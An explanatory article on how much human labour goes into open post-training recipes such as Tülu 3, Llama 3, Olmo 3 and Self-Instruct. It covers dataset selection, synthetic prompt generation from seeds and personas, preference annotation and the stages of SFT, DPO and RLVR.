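# The manual work behind open post-training recipes such as Tulu 3 and Llama 3

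## What is a post-training recipe, and which parts of it are automated?

Post-training is all the training a language model goes through after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training is meant to make the model follow instructions, reason, use tools and refuse harmful requests. A post-training recipe is the full description of this process: the data, the order of the stages, the settings and the tests. In recent recipes, other language models produce much of the data by writing example requests, answering them and grading the answers. People choose and instruct those models, and run the experiments used to decide what goes into the final version. A few unusually detailed reports from 2024 and 2025 give outsiders some idea of how much work that takes.

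### What a base model lacks

Researchers call the product of pretraining a base model. The largest one in Meta's Llama 3 family has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that such a model has a rich understanding of language but does not yet follow instructions or behave as people expect of an assistant. It may answer a question about a leaking tap with five more questions about plumbing, because web pages often list questions that way. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), written by the engineers who trained a small open model called SmolLM3, describes the same gap as the one between "a model that predicts text" and "a model people can actually use".

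Post-training usually has four stages, and *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) documents each of them for the models built at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. The first stage is collecting prompts, which are the requests, questions and tasks on which the model will practise. Every later stage draws on this pool, so the model gets no direct practice at a skill that has no prompts in the pool.

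Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, comes second. The developers pair each prompt with a good response, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive token of that response. According to engineers at Hugging Face, training starts with SFT because almost all base models are too unrefined to benefit from more advanced methods.

SFT only ever shows the model good answers. Preference tuning adds a contrast, because each training example now holds two responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. The method in Tülu 3 is a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and training maximises the average, over all pairs, of

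$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_c)-s(y_r)]\big), \qquad \text{where } s(y)=\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>c</sub>* the chosen response and *y<sub>r</sub>* the rejected one. The term π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under a frozen copy from the start of the stage. The score *s* measures how much likelier a response has become since then, relative to its length. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The whole expression grows as the chosen response becomes likelier than it was under the frozen copy and the rejected one becomes less likely. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to that copy, and the Ai2 team set it to 5. Dividing by the length of each response, |*y*|, counters the tendency of both people and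 models to prefer longer answers.

DPO also takes less compute than older methods. Those methods first train a reward model, a second model that learns from preferences to score any response, and then use reinforcement learning to push the main model towards high scores. When Lambert and colleagues compared the two, a run of the older kind took about 28 hours on two machines and scored slightly lower than DPO, which took about 4 hours on one machine. They had not tuned the older method, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it can perform. DPO's lower compute use let the team try far more versions of the data.

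Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the last stage. The model generates an answer, and a program called a verifier checks it. For a school maths problem, the verifier extracts the final number and compares it with the known solution. For an instruction such as "exactly 3 paragraphs", it counts the paragraphs. A correct answer receives a reward of 10 and a wrong one receives 0. The training procedure then subtracts a penalty that grows as the model diverges from the version that started the stage.

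The scores of the smallest Tülu 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, show what each stage contributed. Its average over twelve tests was 60.6 after SFT, 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after RLVR. Its score on grade-school maths rose more, from 76.2 to 84.3 to 87.6, while its safety score fell from 93.1 to 85.5. Lambert and colleagues themselves chose to weight every test equally in the average, and that choice determines whether such a trade-off counts as progress.

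Recipes differ in their stages. For Llama 3, Meta ran several rounds of SFT and DPO, together with rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, the model generates several responses to a prompt, and only the best-scoring one goes into the training data. Meta avoided more complex reinforcement learning, which it considered less stable and harder to scale.

### One prompt through the Tülu 3 pipeline

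Ai2's researchers chose WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, after a broad survey of public datasets in which they reviewed each candidate by hand. A conversation in WildChat might include a user asking a GPT-4 chatbot to reword an email to a landlord. The researchers rejected an alternative, ShareGPT, because its users had never agreed to let anyone train models on their conversations.

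Where public data left gaps in maths, code and precise instructions, the Tülu 3 team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write prompts. They gave it a one-line description of an imaginary person, such as "a machine learning researcher focused on neural networks", and had it write a task from that person's point of view. According to Ai2's announcement, *Tülu 3*, 57 per cent of the prompts came from public sources and the team generated the other 43 per cent.

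Scripts then process the landlord email request along with the other prompts. They delete empty messages and texts with certain keywords, and they compare prompts with benchmark questions so that the model does not train on questions used to test it. For SFT, the team kept GPT-4's original answer to the landlord request, because they generally kept any response from a human or a frontier model. If a prompt had no answer, or had one from a weaker model, GPT-4o wrote a new one.

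The same request may be used again for preference tuning. A script picks four models at random from a pool, and each writes a reply. GPT-4o then acts as an LLM judge, a language model instructed to rate responses. It rates each reply from 1 to 5 on four aspects. A script averages each reply's ratings, takes the top reply as the chosen one, and picks the rejected one at random from those with a lower average. For part of the data, one reply in the pair comes from Tülu 3's own SFT version, because the team's trials had shown that this raised scores. The pair goes into DPO without anyone at Ai2 having to read the replies.

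RLVR is limited to prompts with a checkable outcome, because no simple program can tell whether an email is polite enough. Ai2 used the training problems from two maths benchmarks, plus requests to which a script had added a constraint such as a paragraph count. It used prompts with these added constraints in both DPO, where an LLM judge grades the replies, and the later RLVR stage, where a verifier grades them.

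| Step | What runs with nobody handling the item | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt enters the pool | Scripts load public datasets; GPT-4o writes new tasks | Which datasets to admit, under which licences; the wording of GPT-4o's instructions and examples |
| Cleaning | Scripts delete flawed or overlapping items | The keywords; how much overlap is too much |
| Response for SFT | Scripts keep an existing answer, or GPT-4o writes one | Which models are good enough to imitate |
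| SFT | The training program runs | The data mix, the learning rate, two passes over the data |
| Preference pair | Four models reply, GPT-4o rates, a script picks the pair | The pool of models, the judge, the rating instructions, the pairing rule |
| DPO | The training program runs | The variant of DPO, the value of β, the preference datasets to include |
| RLVR | The model answers, the verifier checks | The types of task, the verifiers, the size of the reward |
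| Choice of final model | Scripts test saved versions at regular intervals | Which tests count, and which version to release |

Almost everywhere in this table, software handles individual items, while people make decisions about whole datasets and stages. A small amount of human writing can therefore shape a large amount of data. For example, GPT-4o produced nearly 30,000 pairs of instructions and responses from 33 example instructions that the researchers wrote by hand.

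Lambert and colleagues set some entries in the right-hand column early and revised others between training runs. They chose the reward of 10 after a few pilot experiments and never tuned it afterwards. For the data mix, they first built a separate mix and model for each skill, to learn roughly how high each score could go. They then merged the mixes, looked for skills that lagged, and added or removed datasets in response. People had to read the scores and make these changes themselves, because the automation covers only what happens within a run. In the last run, they tested the model every 40 to 100 steps of RLVR and, for the 8-billion-parameter version, kept the checkpoint with the best overall results on a maths test and an instruction-following test.

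### Four documented recipes

Few developers publish enough for anyone to reconstruct a table like the one above. Lambert and colleagues noted that in November 2024, none of the top fifty models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, had public post-training data.

Meta's Llama 3 release is about halfway between closed and fully open. The Llama 3 report, dated 23 July 2024, came with the weights (the trained parameters) of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version. Anyone who accepts the licence can run them. Meta did not release the post-training data, so outsiders cannot verify its description of that data.

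Ai2 published Tülu 3 on 21 November 2024. It starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and replaces Meta's post-training with Ai2's own, first at 8 and 70 billion parameters and later at 405 billion. Ai2 announced it as a release with "every step in the pipeline open". It released the datasets, the code for training and testing the models and for removing benchmark questions from the training data, and the intermediate models after SFT and after DPO. Readers can download and inspect the datasets that Lambert and colleagues say they used at each stage.

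A year later the institute extended the same policy to pretraining. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) present models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with the data and code for every stage, the intermediate models and the training logs. They keep the order of SFT, DPO and RLVR, and run the sequence separately for a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. A third version, for research, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

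SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, is the smallest of the four. It was made by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets and also trains some of its own. The company's *Playbook*, published on 30 October 2025, is more a long narrative of the work, including dead ends and bugs, than a technical report. It covers things that the other three teams had little reason to write down.

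Llama 3 and Tülu 3 are no longer state of the art, but they are still worth studying because their makers wrote down the process. By late 2025, the Instruct versions of Olmo 3 outscored Llama 3 models of comparable size, according to Ettinger and colleagues. On a test of competition mathematics, the later 32-billion-parameter Think version scored 96.2 per cent, while the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 63.0. The two teams may have set up the test differently, though hardly by enough to explain that gap.

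### How to count the work, and why the count falls short

Five things in these reports can be counted. The most direct is the number of items that people wrote or labelled themselves, such as the 33 example instructions. The second is the number of datasets that someone inspected before accepting or rejecting them. The third is the number of hand-set values, which are numbers or rules in the pipeline that a person chose, such as the reward of 10 or the two passes over the SFT data. The fourth is the number of training runs, including each ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component to measure its effect. The fifth is the number of people and the time they spent, as far as anyone recorded them.

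These units have to be counted separately because they represent different amounts of work. An example instruction takes minutes to write, while reviewing a dataset might take an hour or a week, depending on how many older datasets it contains and whether each has a usable licence. Even two hand-set values can take very different amounts of work. The team barely tested the reward of 10, but searched for the learning rates in a series of runs.

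For most of the units, the published number is also a minimum, partly because the teams recorded computing time but seldom recorded how long people worked. The figures in *Tülu 3* imply that the final SFT, DPO and RLVR runs of the smallest model took 192, 80 and 520 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). The paper does not report how many hours researchers spent reviewing the datasets and writing the example instructions.

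When a report gives elapsed time, it is usually the time for the run that worked. Ettinger and colleagues count about 56 days from the start of pretraining to the tests on the finished 32-billion-parameter Think model, with roughly nine of those days spent on post-training. They say this figure mostly reflects applying their best recipe, which they had already developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and excludes research that could have lengthened the timeline considerably.

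Reports are also selective about which experiments they include. Lambert and colleagues' table comparing preference datasets covers only "some" of the mixes they tried, according to its caption. Hugging Face's engineers complain that published reports "only show what worked", and their own experience with SmolLM3 supports this. They were in a hurry and began training before many of the tests existed, and the test for long documents arrived a few days before the release. The final list of tests looks like a plan that the team agreed on before training, and a conventional report would have printed it without this history.

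A count of hand-set values can overstate the manual effort, because teams copy settings from one another. For example, Ai2's check for benchmark questions in training data looks for shared runs of eight words or word pieces, a length the researchers took from earlier work, including the Llama 3 report. Somebody still had to decide that eight was suitable, but that may have taken no work beyond reading a paper.

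The count also leaves out work that other people did earlier. Tülu 3's prompts include a set that volunteers wrote for the Open Assistant project and another, No Robots, that came from expert annotators. In Ai2's recipe, each is a dataset to download, and the labour behind it appears only as a line in a table. The figures for Tülu 3 also exclude the human work behind the models that supplied answers and ratings. GPT-4o, for example, is itself a post-trained model, and whatever work people did to make it passable at writing and judging answers is not counted.

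## Which prompts did people still choose or write by hand?

Researchers at Ai2 wrote only a few dozen of the Tülu 3 prompts themselves. The rest came from existing datasets or from GPT-4o, so the manual work was mostly choosing datasets and deciding what GPT-4o should write about. The Tülu 3 paper (Lambert et al.) lists 21 prompt datasets. Eleven are existing public collections, three extend the group's earlier work on safety and refusals, and the team made the other seven for this recipe.

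### Reviewing datasets and tracing their licences

The team surveyed datasets by dedicated annotators, conversations with real users and text from other models. The researchers put the candidates in a public spreadsheet and manually reviewed each one for variety, the skills it could teach and its legal status.

For variety, Tulu 3 took prompts from WildChat, Open Assistant, No Robots and FLAN v2, a large compilation of older language-processing tasks. It then looked for datasets that taught particular skills, such as solving maths problems, reading scientific papers, handling tables or answering in languages other than English. It could be more selective in fields with many published datasets, such as maths. It rejected some datasets because of restrictive licences and others because they brought no improvement in early SFT experiments.

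Lambert and colleagues traced the parts of public datasets back by hand to check their licences, and removed those with problems. They did this because many public datasets are assembled from older ones, and a collection's licence does not guarantee that its maker had the right to include every part. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, for example, combines prompts from at least four others, including FLAN v2, which is itself a compilation.

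Tulu 3 excluded ShareGPT because its users had not consented. For the same reason, it removed the ShareGPT portion of UltraFeedback and dropped HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, whose prompts drew on ShareGPT. It was also unclear exactly which conversations the ShareGPT data included. The team behind Vicuna, an early open chatbot, had trained on it without releasing their exact copy, and later projects mostly used a version that other people had reconstructed.

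The published account of these choices is slightly inconsistent. The text lists part of a dataset called Daring-Anteater among those chosen for precise instructions, but the table of prompts omits it. The appendix lists it among the datasets left out of training, with a 30.7 per cent overlap with a maths benchmark. The team probably included it at first and removed it later, which would mean they reviewed the datasets more than once.

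The team later tested the effect of a single choice by training the 8-billion-parameter model without WildChat. After SFT, its score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, was 7.5 instead of 12.4, and its average over all tests was 1.2 points lower.

### Where the 23 million candidates came from

Lambert and colleagues put about two-thirds of their candidate prompts into the SFT mix (889,344 of 1,355,170), leaving aside one collection of maths problems, OpenMathInstruct 2. That collection supplies 21,972,791 candidates, and the team took 50,000 of them. Including it lowers the share to about 4 per cent (939,344 of 23,327,961), because it makes up 94 per cent of all the candidates.

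The remaining third also needed few decisions. The team reserved two datasets for later stages, used smaller samples of five others, and put twelve into SFT at their full listed size. Choosing a sample size affects the balance of the data mix, but it doesn't require anyone to read all 21.9 million maths problems.

The pool also leaves out the datasets that failed the review, the selection step that took the most judgement. These include HelpSteer2, ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations that overlapped with many of the team's benchmarks. For two of the safety datasets, the 50,000 prompts listed are already a sample from a larger original. The 4 per cent figure therefore depends on which prompts the total includes. It would be lower if the total included the rejected datasets, and far higher if the team had listed only the 50,000 maths problems it used.

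### How 33 instructions became 29,980

Among the prompts that GPT-4o wrote, the human contribution is clearest in the set for precise instructions. Lambert and colleagues began with the 25 types of constraint in IFEval, a public benchmark of instructions that a program can check. They wrote one or two example instructions for each type, 33 in total. These examples are called seeds because GPT-4o wrote the rest of the dataset from them.

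The personas, one-line descriptions of imaginary people, came from Persona Hub, a published collection from which the team took about 250,000. The team used a template to combine a persona, one seed and the constraints to include, and prompted GPT-4o to write an instruction that this person might give, without answering it. For instance, given a beekeeper and a limit on paragraphs, GPT-4o might write a request for exactly three paragraphs of advice on preparing a hive for winter. The team then used a second template to have GPT-4o respond to each instruction while satisfying every constraint. This produced 29,980 pairs of instructions and responses, about 900 for each seed.

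The personas add variety. Language models that receive the same request repeatedly tend to repeat themselves, a problem known as mode collapse. Changing the persona changes the subject each time without anyone having to write another example.

For maths and programming, the team wrote only the templates and no seeds. Given a persona and a template, GPT-4o produced about 220,000 maths problems and 35,000 Python questions. GPT-4o also solved the maths problems, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs. In the template for hard maths, the team requested a problem that "only top talents" can solve, with no more than two sub-problems. In the Python template, they requested a question in the style of the programming forum Stack Overflow that a beginner or intermediate programmer could answer.

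The paper's appendix includes seven such templates, each only a few lines long. One of them is used to create DPO data. GPT-4o rewrites an instruction to remove one constraint, and a response to the rewritten instruction becomes the rejected response to the original. Together, the persona datasets supply about 285,000 prompts, or three in ten of those in the SFT mix, so a template's wording about difficulty or format can affect tens of thousands of training examples.

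When the researchers removed all the persona data from SFT, the IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Other scores changed much less. A coding test fell from 86.2 to 84.5 and a competition maths test from 31.5 to 30.1. Grade-school maths rose from 76.2 to 76.8, although the paper's text includes it among the scores that dropped. The large effect on IFEval needs some caution, since the team took its list of constraints from that benchmark. The model was trained on the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests, so the score alone cannot show how well it would follow others.

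The smallest dataset in the table has 24 "hardcoded" prompts and is the only one whose responses the team says it wrote by hand. The prompts most likely concern the model's own name and maker. Scripts had deleted responses with information about models and their developers from the other data, so the model needed another source for these facts. The team repeated each prompt ten times, so the dataset supplies 240 of the 939,344 examples.

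### Self-Instruct and its 175 seed tasks

Growing a dataset from a few handwritten examples goes back to *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example, and avoided consulting existing datasets. They then used GPT-3, a base model, to generate more tasks.

In each round, a script drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3 in earlier rounds, and put them in a numbered list for GPT-3 to continue. GPT-3 then classified each new task as a classification task or not, with 31 labelled seeds as examples. For most tasks it wrote an input and then the output. For classification tasks it wrote the label first and then a matching input, because when it wrote the inputs first, they leaned towards one label. For grammar checking, for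 example, it usually wrote sentences with no errors.

Scripts filtered the results, adding a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. (ROUGE-L measures how much two texts overlap, using the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order.) The scripts also deleted tasks that mentioned images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not handle. The process produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 per seed, and generating them cost around $600.

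Wang and colleagues call their method "almost annotation-free". Training GPT-3 on data it had generated raised its score on a benchmark of unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had learned from human annotations, scored 40.8.

The quality of the data was mixed, however. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92 per cent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 per cent of the outputs were acceptable. In 54 per cent of the examples, every part was valid. At that rate, each seed would have yielded about 160 sound examples and 140 flawed ones.

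Wang and colleagues wrote another 252 tasks by hand for testing, based on things that users might really want, and two of the researchers rated the models' answers. They wrote more tasks to evaluate the method than to start it, and a ratio of output to seed tasks leaves out these 252.

Tülu 3 and Self-Instruct get variety in different ways. Self-Instruct prompted GPT-3 with eight examples at a time, let it generate any kind of task, and used a similarity filter to catch repeats. Tülu 3 prompted GPT-4o with one example, along with a persona and a constraint that the researchers had specified. This gives people closer control over which skill the data teaches, but they have to choose the skill and its varieties beforehand.

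### What Olmo 3 reused

A year after Tülu 3, Ai2 built Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3, largely from existing prompts. The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter Think model has 2,268,468 entries from sixteen listed sources. Ettinger and colleagues describe only two of these sources as consisting of prompts new to Olmo 3. One has 223,123 instructions based on personas, and the other has 290 prompts about the model's identity. Together they make up about a tenth of the set.

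Much of the rest came from Tülu 3, including its safety prompts and its selections from WildChat and Open Assistant. The team added WildChat conversations that Tülu 3 had not used, and attached new constraints to older prompts. The old responses lacked the written-out reasoning needed to train the Think model, so the team used two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, to generate new ones for many of the old prompts. Prompts that people have already found and cleared can be reused for several generations of models, even when the original responses are out of date.

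OpenThoughts3, another group's collection of reasoning problems, supplied about 41 per cent of Olmo 3's entries. It contains each maths problem 16 times with different solutions, so its 752,997 maths entries represent roughly 47,000 distinct problems. The 466,677 Python entries also include up to 16 responses per prompt. Olmo 3's total is therefore mainly a count of responses and cannot be compared directly with Tülu 3's 939,344 prompts.

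Ettinger and colleagues created the persona instructions with the Tülu 3 procedure, but used personas from a different collection. QwQ-32B wrote the responses, and a verifier for each constraint discarded responses that violated it.

The later stages also used existing prompts. The preference data for the Think model uses 200,000 prompts, including about 22,000 that GPT-4o wrote for Tülu 3 from personas. It also includes 1,089 prompts from Daring-Anteater, which is absent from Tülu 3's table. The reinforcement learning set has 104,869 prompts, including some college-level questions that subject experts originally wrote for exams. For training in web search, the team combined questions from public benchmarks with prompts whose users had consented to their release, which avoids the problem with ShareGPT.

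People still selected the sources, mostly by deciding which datasets to try. When the team tested each category of data by adding it to a small base mix, nearly every dataset helped on at least one test. The final mix kept a portion of everything tested, so the experiments eliminated little.

Some problems were visible only in the prompts themselves. WildChat contains a lot of role-play. In an intermediate sample of 57,819 general prompts for reinforcement learning, the names of two characters from the same video game, Natsuki and Monika, appeared 1,284 and 1,243 times. Ettinger and colleagues limited each character to ten prompts. A script can apply such a limit, but someone had to notice that it was needed. The team then removed leftover maths and coding requests by hand. Before training the 32-billion-parameter model, they removed another 14,552 SFT entries, such as requests to generate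 a photo and responses in which the model gave itself another model's name.

### Does a high ratio of output to seeds mean little human work?

The ratio of output to human-written examples varies widely across datasets. The table includes *REFINE-AF* (2025), which used small open models to generate instructions.

| Dataset | Examples written by people | Instructions or problems generated | Output per example |
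|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, general tasks | 175 | 52,445 | about 300 |
| *REFINE-AF*, general tasks | the same 175 | about 15,000 | about 86 |
| Lambert and colleagues, precise instructions | 33 | 29,980 | about 900 |
| Lambert and colleagues, maths and Python | 0 | about 255,000 | undefined |

The ratio is a poor measure of labour. Two projects share the same 175 seeds, and *REFINE-AF* added none of its own, yet one ratio is more than three times the other. The smaller dataset took about 20 days to generate, so computing time may well have limited its size. In Tülu 3, people seem to have chosen the sizes. The persona datasets contain 149,960, 49,980, 34,999, 29,980 and 20,000 prompts, which suggests that someone set round targets and the keyword filters then removed a few items.

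When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on samples of different sizes, human ratings of its answers barely improved beyond 16,000 instructions. Stopping there would have cut the ratio of instructions to seeds from 300 to about 90 with little loss of quality. Having a stronger model rewrite the outputs improved the results by 10 per cent, with no change in the number of seeds or instructions.

The ratio also leaves out most of what people decided. Before writing any seeds, the Ai2 team compared its earlier recipe with newer models and picked the skills where it lagged. Other researchers had already defined the 25 constraints and assembled the personas. For refusals, the team used a taxonomy from its earlier work, which separates unsafe requests from those that are, for example, incomplete or impossible to answer. None of these decisions appear in the 33 seeds, and they were nearly all the human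 input for maths and Python.

Still, the team saved a lot of writing time. At five minutes each, writing 29,980 instructions by hand would take one person about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of work, while writing 33 would take less than three hours. Even if the templates, the choice of constraints and some failed attempts added several weeks, the team would have saved most of that time. It could also reuse the work, as Olmo 3 shows. If the later persona set started from the same 33 seeds, it yielded almost 6,800 instructions per seed.

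Leaving a type of constraint off the list would have removed that type from the entire persona set, but rewording one of the 33 seeds would probably have changed little, because GPT-4o had to adapt it to a new persona every time. When Ai2 returned to precise instructions for Olmo 3, it kept the general procedure but added new constraints and changed the source of the personas.

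## How much human annotation did Llama 3 and later models use alongside synthetic data?

For Tülu 3, researchers at Ai2 wrote a few dozen examples by hand and had GPT-4o grade the answers. Meta used far more human labour for Llama 3, but it published only one absolute figure. The April 2024 model card for the first two Llama 3 models lists "over 10M human-annotated examples" in the fine-tuning data. Annotators probably wrote few of the answers in those examples. They mainly wrote prompts, talked to models and judged the replies.

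### Why Meta's annotators stopped writing answers

Meta relied more on human-written examples for Llama 2, released in July 2023. The team began with public SFT datasets but found that many lacked variety and quality. They set aside millions of these examples and hired annotators through outside vendors to write both the prompts and the answers. They stopped after 27,540 examples. The model's own answers were often as good as the human ones when the team compared them on a set of 180 examples.

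Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for both generations, described this change in a July 2024 interview with the podcast Latent Space. He had millions of dollars for annotation and at first planned to buy another 100,000 written answers, plus a few comparisons because everyone else was collecting them. After a few weeks, an evaluation showed that the model usually wrote better answers than the annotators. He suspected that the annotators were poor, but after looking into it he concluded that the model was good.

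Scialom explains that a model trained to imitate people also learns their mistakes. Comparing two answers takes less skill than writing one. He says he is terrible at writing a haiku about language models but can easily tell which of two he prefers. Annotators can therefore push a model towards answers they could not have written themselves.

Comparing answers only works if people can recognise the better one, which is harder for a long program than for a haiku. Scialom called it an open research question whether written solutions are better for code, where a program either works or doesn't. But he said that comparisons cost less, were easier to scale up and generally led to better performance.

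Meta then collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2, about 51 for every written example. For Llama 3, it skipped most of the human-written examples. A new base model needs some SFT before annotators can usefully compare its replies, and Scialom recalls that Llama 2 took about 10,000 written examples to reach that point. His team expected human answers to be worse than Llama 2's, so it had Llama 2 answer the prompts instead.

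### From a conversation to training data

An annotator working on Llama 3 wrote a prompt and received two replies, each from a different model. Meta trained these models on different data mixes and with different methods, so that one might be stronger at code, for example. The annotator chose the better reply and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. The annotator made this comparison at every turn of the conversation.

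Meta also encouraged annotators to improve the chosen reply, either by editing it or by telling the model what to fix. Some prompts therefore have three ranked replies, with the edited one at the top. Scialom told Latent Space that editing helps when both replies are very bad, for instance when the model writes two programs and neither works. A comparison alone could only teach the model to prefer the less faulty program.

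Meta trained a reward model on the comparisons and also used the most recent ones for DPO. For SFT, it reused the annotators' prompts with rejection sampling. The latest Llama 3 model typically generated 10 to 30 new replies to each prompt, and the reward model chose among them, so the annotators' judgements indirectly affected the choice even though they hadn't read these replies.

Meta used the four grades differently in the two generations. For Llama 2, it trained the reward model to minimise

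$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m\big)$$

where *r* is the reward model's score for a reply to the prompt *x*, and *y<sub>c</sub>* and *y<sub>r</sub>* are the chosen and rejected replies. The margin *m* was larger when the annotator had a stronger preference, so the reward model had to put more distance between a significantly better reply and its rival than between two similar ones. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the amount of data grew. It used the grades as a filter instead, training on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better" and discarding pairs with similar replies. It therefore paid for some judgements that it never trained on, though it does not say how many.

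Meta ran six rounds of this process. In each round it collected new comparisons of its latest models and trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far. For DPO it mainly used the newest batches, because their replies were closest to what the current model would write. Meta could also use the comparisons to check whether a new model beat the previous one, since annotators often saw a reply from each.

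As the models improved, Meta asked annotators for more complex prompts, aimed at areas where Llama 3 still lagged. Scialom also says the annotators worked with the largest model, and that the data they collected with it improved the smaller ones.

### What the published figures leave out

The Llama 3 report describes the preference data and the SFT data only in percentages and averages.

| Type of data | Share of human comparisons | Average turns | Share of SFT examples | Average turns |
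|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 4.1 | 52.66% | 6.3 |
| Code | 6.93% | 3.2 | 14.89% | 2.7 |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 1.8 | 3.01% | 2.7 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 1.6 | 21.19% | 3.1 |
| Exam-like questions | not listed | – | 8.14% | 2.3 |
| Long documents | not listed | – | 0.11% | 6.7 |
| All | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 4.7 |

Code, reasoning and tools make up about 13 per cent of the comparisons but 36 per cent of the SFT examples. This fits Meta's account that models produced much of the SFT data for these skills. However, Meta selected the two sets separately, so their categories may not match exactly.

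The prompts in the comparisons average 44.5 tokens and the replies average 284, so an annotator would have had to read two replies of roughly 210 words each at every turn. Coding comparisons required more reading, with prompts averaging 113.8 tokens and replies averaging 462.9.

Meta gives no totals for comparisons, conversations or SFT examples. It does not say how many annotators it used, how long they worked or what they earned. Its SFT figures do not separate human-written answers from model-written ones. Meta says only that it used "small amounts" of human-curated data alongside the model-written answers.

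The Llama 3 model card reports 10 million human-annotated examples, about seven times as many as Llama 2's comparisons and written examples combined. Comparisons made up 98 per cent of the Llama 2 total, so they probably make up most of the Llama 3 total too. But Meta does not define a human-annotated example, and the figure could include data left over from Llama 2. The figure also predates the 405-billion-parameter model.

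Meta split conversations into one example per turn, so 10 million examples would correspond to about 2.6 million conversations at 3.8 turns each. If each example took two minutes, roughly the time it takes to read both replies, the total would exceed 330,000 hours, or about 190 years of full-time work. This rough estimate suggests that Llama 3 took far more human labour than Tülu 3's 33 example instructions.

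### What people did for each skill

Some of the growth came from skills neglected in the Llama 2 project. Scialom told Latent Space that his team had done no annotation for code, reasoning or other languages, because they had to build everything from scratch and limit the project's scope. For Llama 3, Meta added human work in these areas and used models to limit how much was needed.

For code, Meta first trained a specialist model by continuing pretraining on a trillion tokens, more than 85 per cent of them code. It used this model to collect better annotations throughout the later rounds of post-training. The team had found that Llama 3 made syntax errors and struggled to fix bugs. They thought intensive human annotation could in theory solve these problems, but that models could produce more data at a lower cost and without being limited by annotators' expertise.

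Models generated more than 2.7 million coding examples for SFT. For about a million of these, Llama 3 wrote a solution to a programming problem and tests for it, then revised its work if anything failed. Meta added this testing and revision because training the largest model on its own output had not helped and had sometimes made it worse. Running the code gave Llama 3 feedback without an annotator having to review it.

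In mathematics, people wrote some of the questions and Llama 3 wrote the solutions. Good questions become scarcer as they get harder, and few come with the step-by-step solutions needed for training. Meta drew up a taxonomy of mathematical skills and asked people to write questions in areas where the model did badly. Llama 3 then wrote several solutions to each question, and Meta kept those that reached the correct answer. Meta also used models to look for errors in the intermediate steps.

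Meta relied more on people for languages other than English. It again trained a specialist model, this time on 90 per cent multilingual data, to help collect better annotations. Linguists and native speakers wrote mostly open-ended prompts based on real uses. Their annotations made up only 2.4 per cent of the multilingual SFT data, but model-written replies to annotators' prompts made up another 18.8 per cent. Existing datasets for other language tasks made up 44.2 per cent, and translated reasoning problems the remaining 34.6 per cent.

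Meta mostly avoided translating English data automatically because translations can sound unnatural, carry over gender or cultural bias, and leave a model with tasks rooted only in English-speaking cultures. It made an exception for mathematical reasoning, where the language was simple enough that the translations had few or no problems.

Tool use needed a different kind of annotation because Llama 3 might search the web, read the results and run a program before giving an answer. Annotators compared pairs of individual messages, rather than only final answers, so that they could show which step went wrong. If both messages had major problems, they edited one. The chosen or edited message became part of the conversation, and the model continued from there. Annotators could not change what the tools returned.

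Meta first trained Llama 3 on synthetic examples of tool use so that annotators would have fewer mistakes to correct. The annotators started with single requests, moved on to conversations, and finally worked on tasks with several steps and data analysis. They also covered 12 types of uploaded file and harder cases, such as tool calls that did not produce a satisfactory answer. For tool use, unlike most other skills, Meta did not have the reward model select from many replies, because this had not improved results on its tool benchmarks.

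Annotators also wrote system prompts, which are standing instructions for a whole conversation, and then tested in conversation whether Llama 3 followed them. One of Meta's examples sets up a meal-planning assistant for a family with three teenagers and two preschoolers, and includes rules about leftovers and budget. Annotators would have needed several turns to check whether a model was still applying such details.

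For long documents, Meta relied mainly on models because it considered human annotation largely impractical. These SFT examples average more than 38,000 tokens, which would take a person around two hours to read. Earlier versions of Llama 3 wrote questions about sections of long documents, or summarised the sections and then combined the summaries. Meta used only short examples in DPO, which did not harm performance on long documents if the SFT model already handled them well.

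Meta also automated most of its work on factual accuracy. It wanted Llama 3 to answer the questions it could answer correctly and decline the others, and an annotator cannot tell which are which from the correct answers alone. Llama 3 generated a question from a passage in its pretraining data, answered it several times, and checked the answers against the passage. If they were consistently informative but wrong, it wrote a refusal for use in training. Meta also collected a limited set of labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory claims are common, but does not say who labelled it.

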